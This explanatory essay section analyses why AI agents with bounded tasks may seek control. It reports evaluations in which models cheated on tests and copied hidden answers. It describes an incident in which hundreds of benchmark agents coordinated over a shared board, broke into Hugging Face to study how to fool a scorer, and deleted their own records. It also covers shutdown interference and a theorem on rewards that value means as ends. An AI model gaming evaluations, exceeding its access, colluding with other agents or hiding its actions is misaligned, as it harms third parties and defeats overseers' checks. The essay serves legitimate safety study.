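More recent models have not all improved. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also tries to estimate the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when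 it counted as success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at hacking tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

People who build systems to write fast kernels still take precautions against cheating. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) describes a filter that rejects programs that alter the timing functions. The system's instructions also discourage cheating, but the designers don't rely on them to prevent it.

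These results support the claim that a system with a small task can have reason to interfere with whatever measures its success, which is narrower than instrumental convergence. The jobs were limited and had honest solutions, and some of the models gave the expected benefit as their reason for interfering. But a model that edits a benchmark gains control over one number, not lasting resources or protection from shutdown, and a model that copies an answer from a stray file gains no additional control.

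### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent has to break into one target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Hundreds of the agents instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. In a summary of the same title as METR's report,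 Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into the target. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI had not implemented a check on how the agents got them. But the agents had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would include this check. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive was to fool the scorer rather than to steal answers.

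Their reasoning closely resembles the argument about residual doubt. Each agent had a small task and already had a correct answer, but didn't expect it to count. The coffee robot could gain at most 0.01 from control, but an agent that thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of passing can gain up to 0.95. Even a small task then gives it a strong reason to seek control.

Some agents also deleted local records of what they had done, even though they recognised that the scorer probably used different records. One reasoned that "perhaps deletion helps". As with the paperclip machine's recounts, a tiny expected benefit is enough to motivate an action when nothing counts against it.

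The incident is weaker evidence on whether the agents could have finished their tasks without extra control. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online discussion of the findings, one commenter cited an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs had this problem. The commenter argued that the benchmark was a major cause of the behaviour, since agents were told to hack and warned that they would fail if they used another method, and many had no legitimate way to succeed. An agent with an impossible task could have reported the problem, but that wouldn't have earned a pass.

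AISI saw something similar with a single agent after accidentally giving it an unsolvable hacking task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation system, which triggered a security alert but did no damage. In both incidents, limited tasks led to serious intrusions, but they tell us less about what the same models would do with a task they could complete.

The agents' cooperation is also hard to explain by separate bounded goals. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Those recruiting helpers looked for agents that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them. These agents had little to lose by helping, but that doesn't explain why they would help. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which goes beyond the task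 OpenAI assigned to each of them.

Imitation may also have contributed. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They had similar goals, but they could also read hundreds of messages from others doing the same thing. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out. METR couldn't query the main model, so it couldn't test whether agents with solvable tasks, or without a board to read, would have behaved differently.

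### Unclear instructions and trained habits

A model may cheat because it doesn't understand that a method is off limits, but that can't explain every case. METR thinks the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, and AISI found that models, when asked, called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. However, AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task.

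Poor work can look like cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. They count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent that tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together also produces a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if a lack of skill caused many of them.

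Training can also produce a habit of exploiting evaluations. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited Thaman's tasks more than twenty times as often as V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows how such a habit could begin. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 produced six kinds of fake solution, including programs that ran a new kernel and ignored its result. If the reward had counted these as successes, training would have encouraged more of them.

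An agent that exploits an evaluation for instrumental reasons should do so more often when the benefit is larger, while an agent acting from habit may do so whether or not it helps. Two of Thaman's results fit the instrumental explanation. All thirteen models exploited the evaluation more often in the harder versions, where honest solutions took about twice as many steps. In long chains of tasks, the rate rose sharply at the first step whose result the model couldn't check, where it would be least certain of success. But habit could also produce these results if training had rewarded shortcuts mainly on difficult problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the difficulty the same and change only whether the shortcut improves the score.

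The same uncertainty affects experiments on shutdown during finite tasks. Some models have interfered with the shutdown mechanism, but how often they did so depended heavily on the instructions.

### When the means become part of the goal

Training can also go wrong by teaching a system to value a means for its own sake. The system's interest in that means then won't end with the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

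Their proof uses a model with three states, which fits a coffee robot well. The robot waits for orders, and at each step there is a 1 in 100 chance that one arrives. It then picks up a cup, which costs 1, and can either deliver the coffee on the next step or go on holding the cup. A delivery earns 1,000, after which the robot returns to waiting. If it always delivers, a full cycle takes an average of 102 steps, so its average reward per step is

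$$\frac{1000-1}{100+1+1}\approx 9.8.$$

If it holds the first cup for ever, its average is −1, the lowest the model allows.

Suppose the designers add a reward of 50 for each step the robot holds a cup, because this usually means that coffee is on its way. The robot can then average 50 per step by keeping the cup and never delivering anything. Delivering averages only about 10.3 per step, even though the reward for a delivery is twenty times larger, because the robot has to wait a long time for the next order after each one.

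Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of a state, meaning how much reward the best policy can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. A cup in the hand has a high value because a delivery comes next, even though holding it earns nothing in itself. The flawed reward is, up to a change of scale and an added constant,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

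where $\beta$ is the degree to which it treats means as ends. For the coffee robot, the averages are:

| Reward the robot maximises | Average if it delivers | Average if it keeps holding the cup |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, $\beta=0$ | 9.8 | −1 |
| Slight mixture, $\beta=0.02$ | 10.0 | 18.6 |

With these numbers, the robot stops delivering once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.1 per cent. By the theorem, the same thing happens with any mixture, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough.

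Such mixtures can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone comparing two short videos of a robot may prefer the one where it picks up a cup, because they expect coffee to follow. A common learning method assumes that people judge only what happens in the video, so it assigns reward to holding the cup. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

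In a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward, but near the top of the ladder the agent could keep collecting the learned reward. In an earlier experiment with a boat-racing game, designers wanted an agent to finish laps as quickly as possible and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

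This undermines LeCun's reassurance that a robot with a bounded task has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has delivered its coffee. His point holds if staying on is only a means to delivering the coffee. If training has also attached a small reward to staying on, the robot still has a reason to avoid shutdown after delivery, and may have a reason to delay the delivery. Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which people want the agent to shut down, but it learns to value the steps towards shutdown in themselves and so stays on to keep taking them.

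The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the danger depends on the agent being able to collect the smaller reward repeatedly. If the coffee robot earned a reward of 50 for picking up a cup only once per order, it would gain nothing by holding the cup longer and would deliver it. Designers can set this limit in a reward they write themselves, but doing so is harder when the mixture is hidden in a reward the system learned.

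One way to look for such a mixture is to watch what an agent does once its actions can no longer help its task. A purely instrumental interest in staying on, or in understanding a scorer, should then disappear. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident believed they could no longer pass, yet kept helping others study the scorer. They may have been loyal to their peers, or training may have made beating a scorer rewarding in itself.
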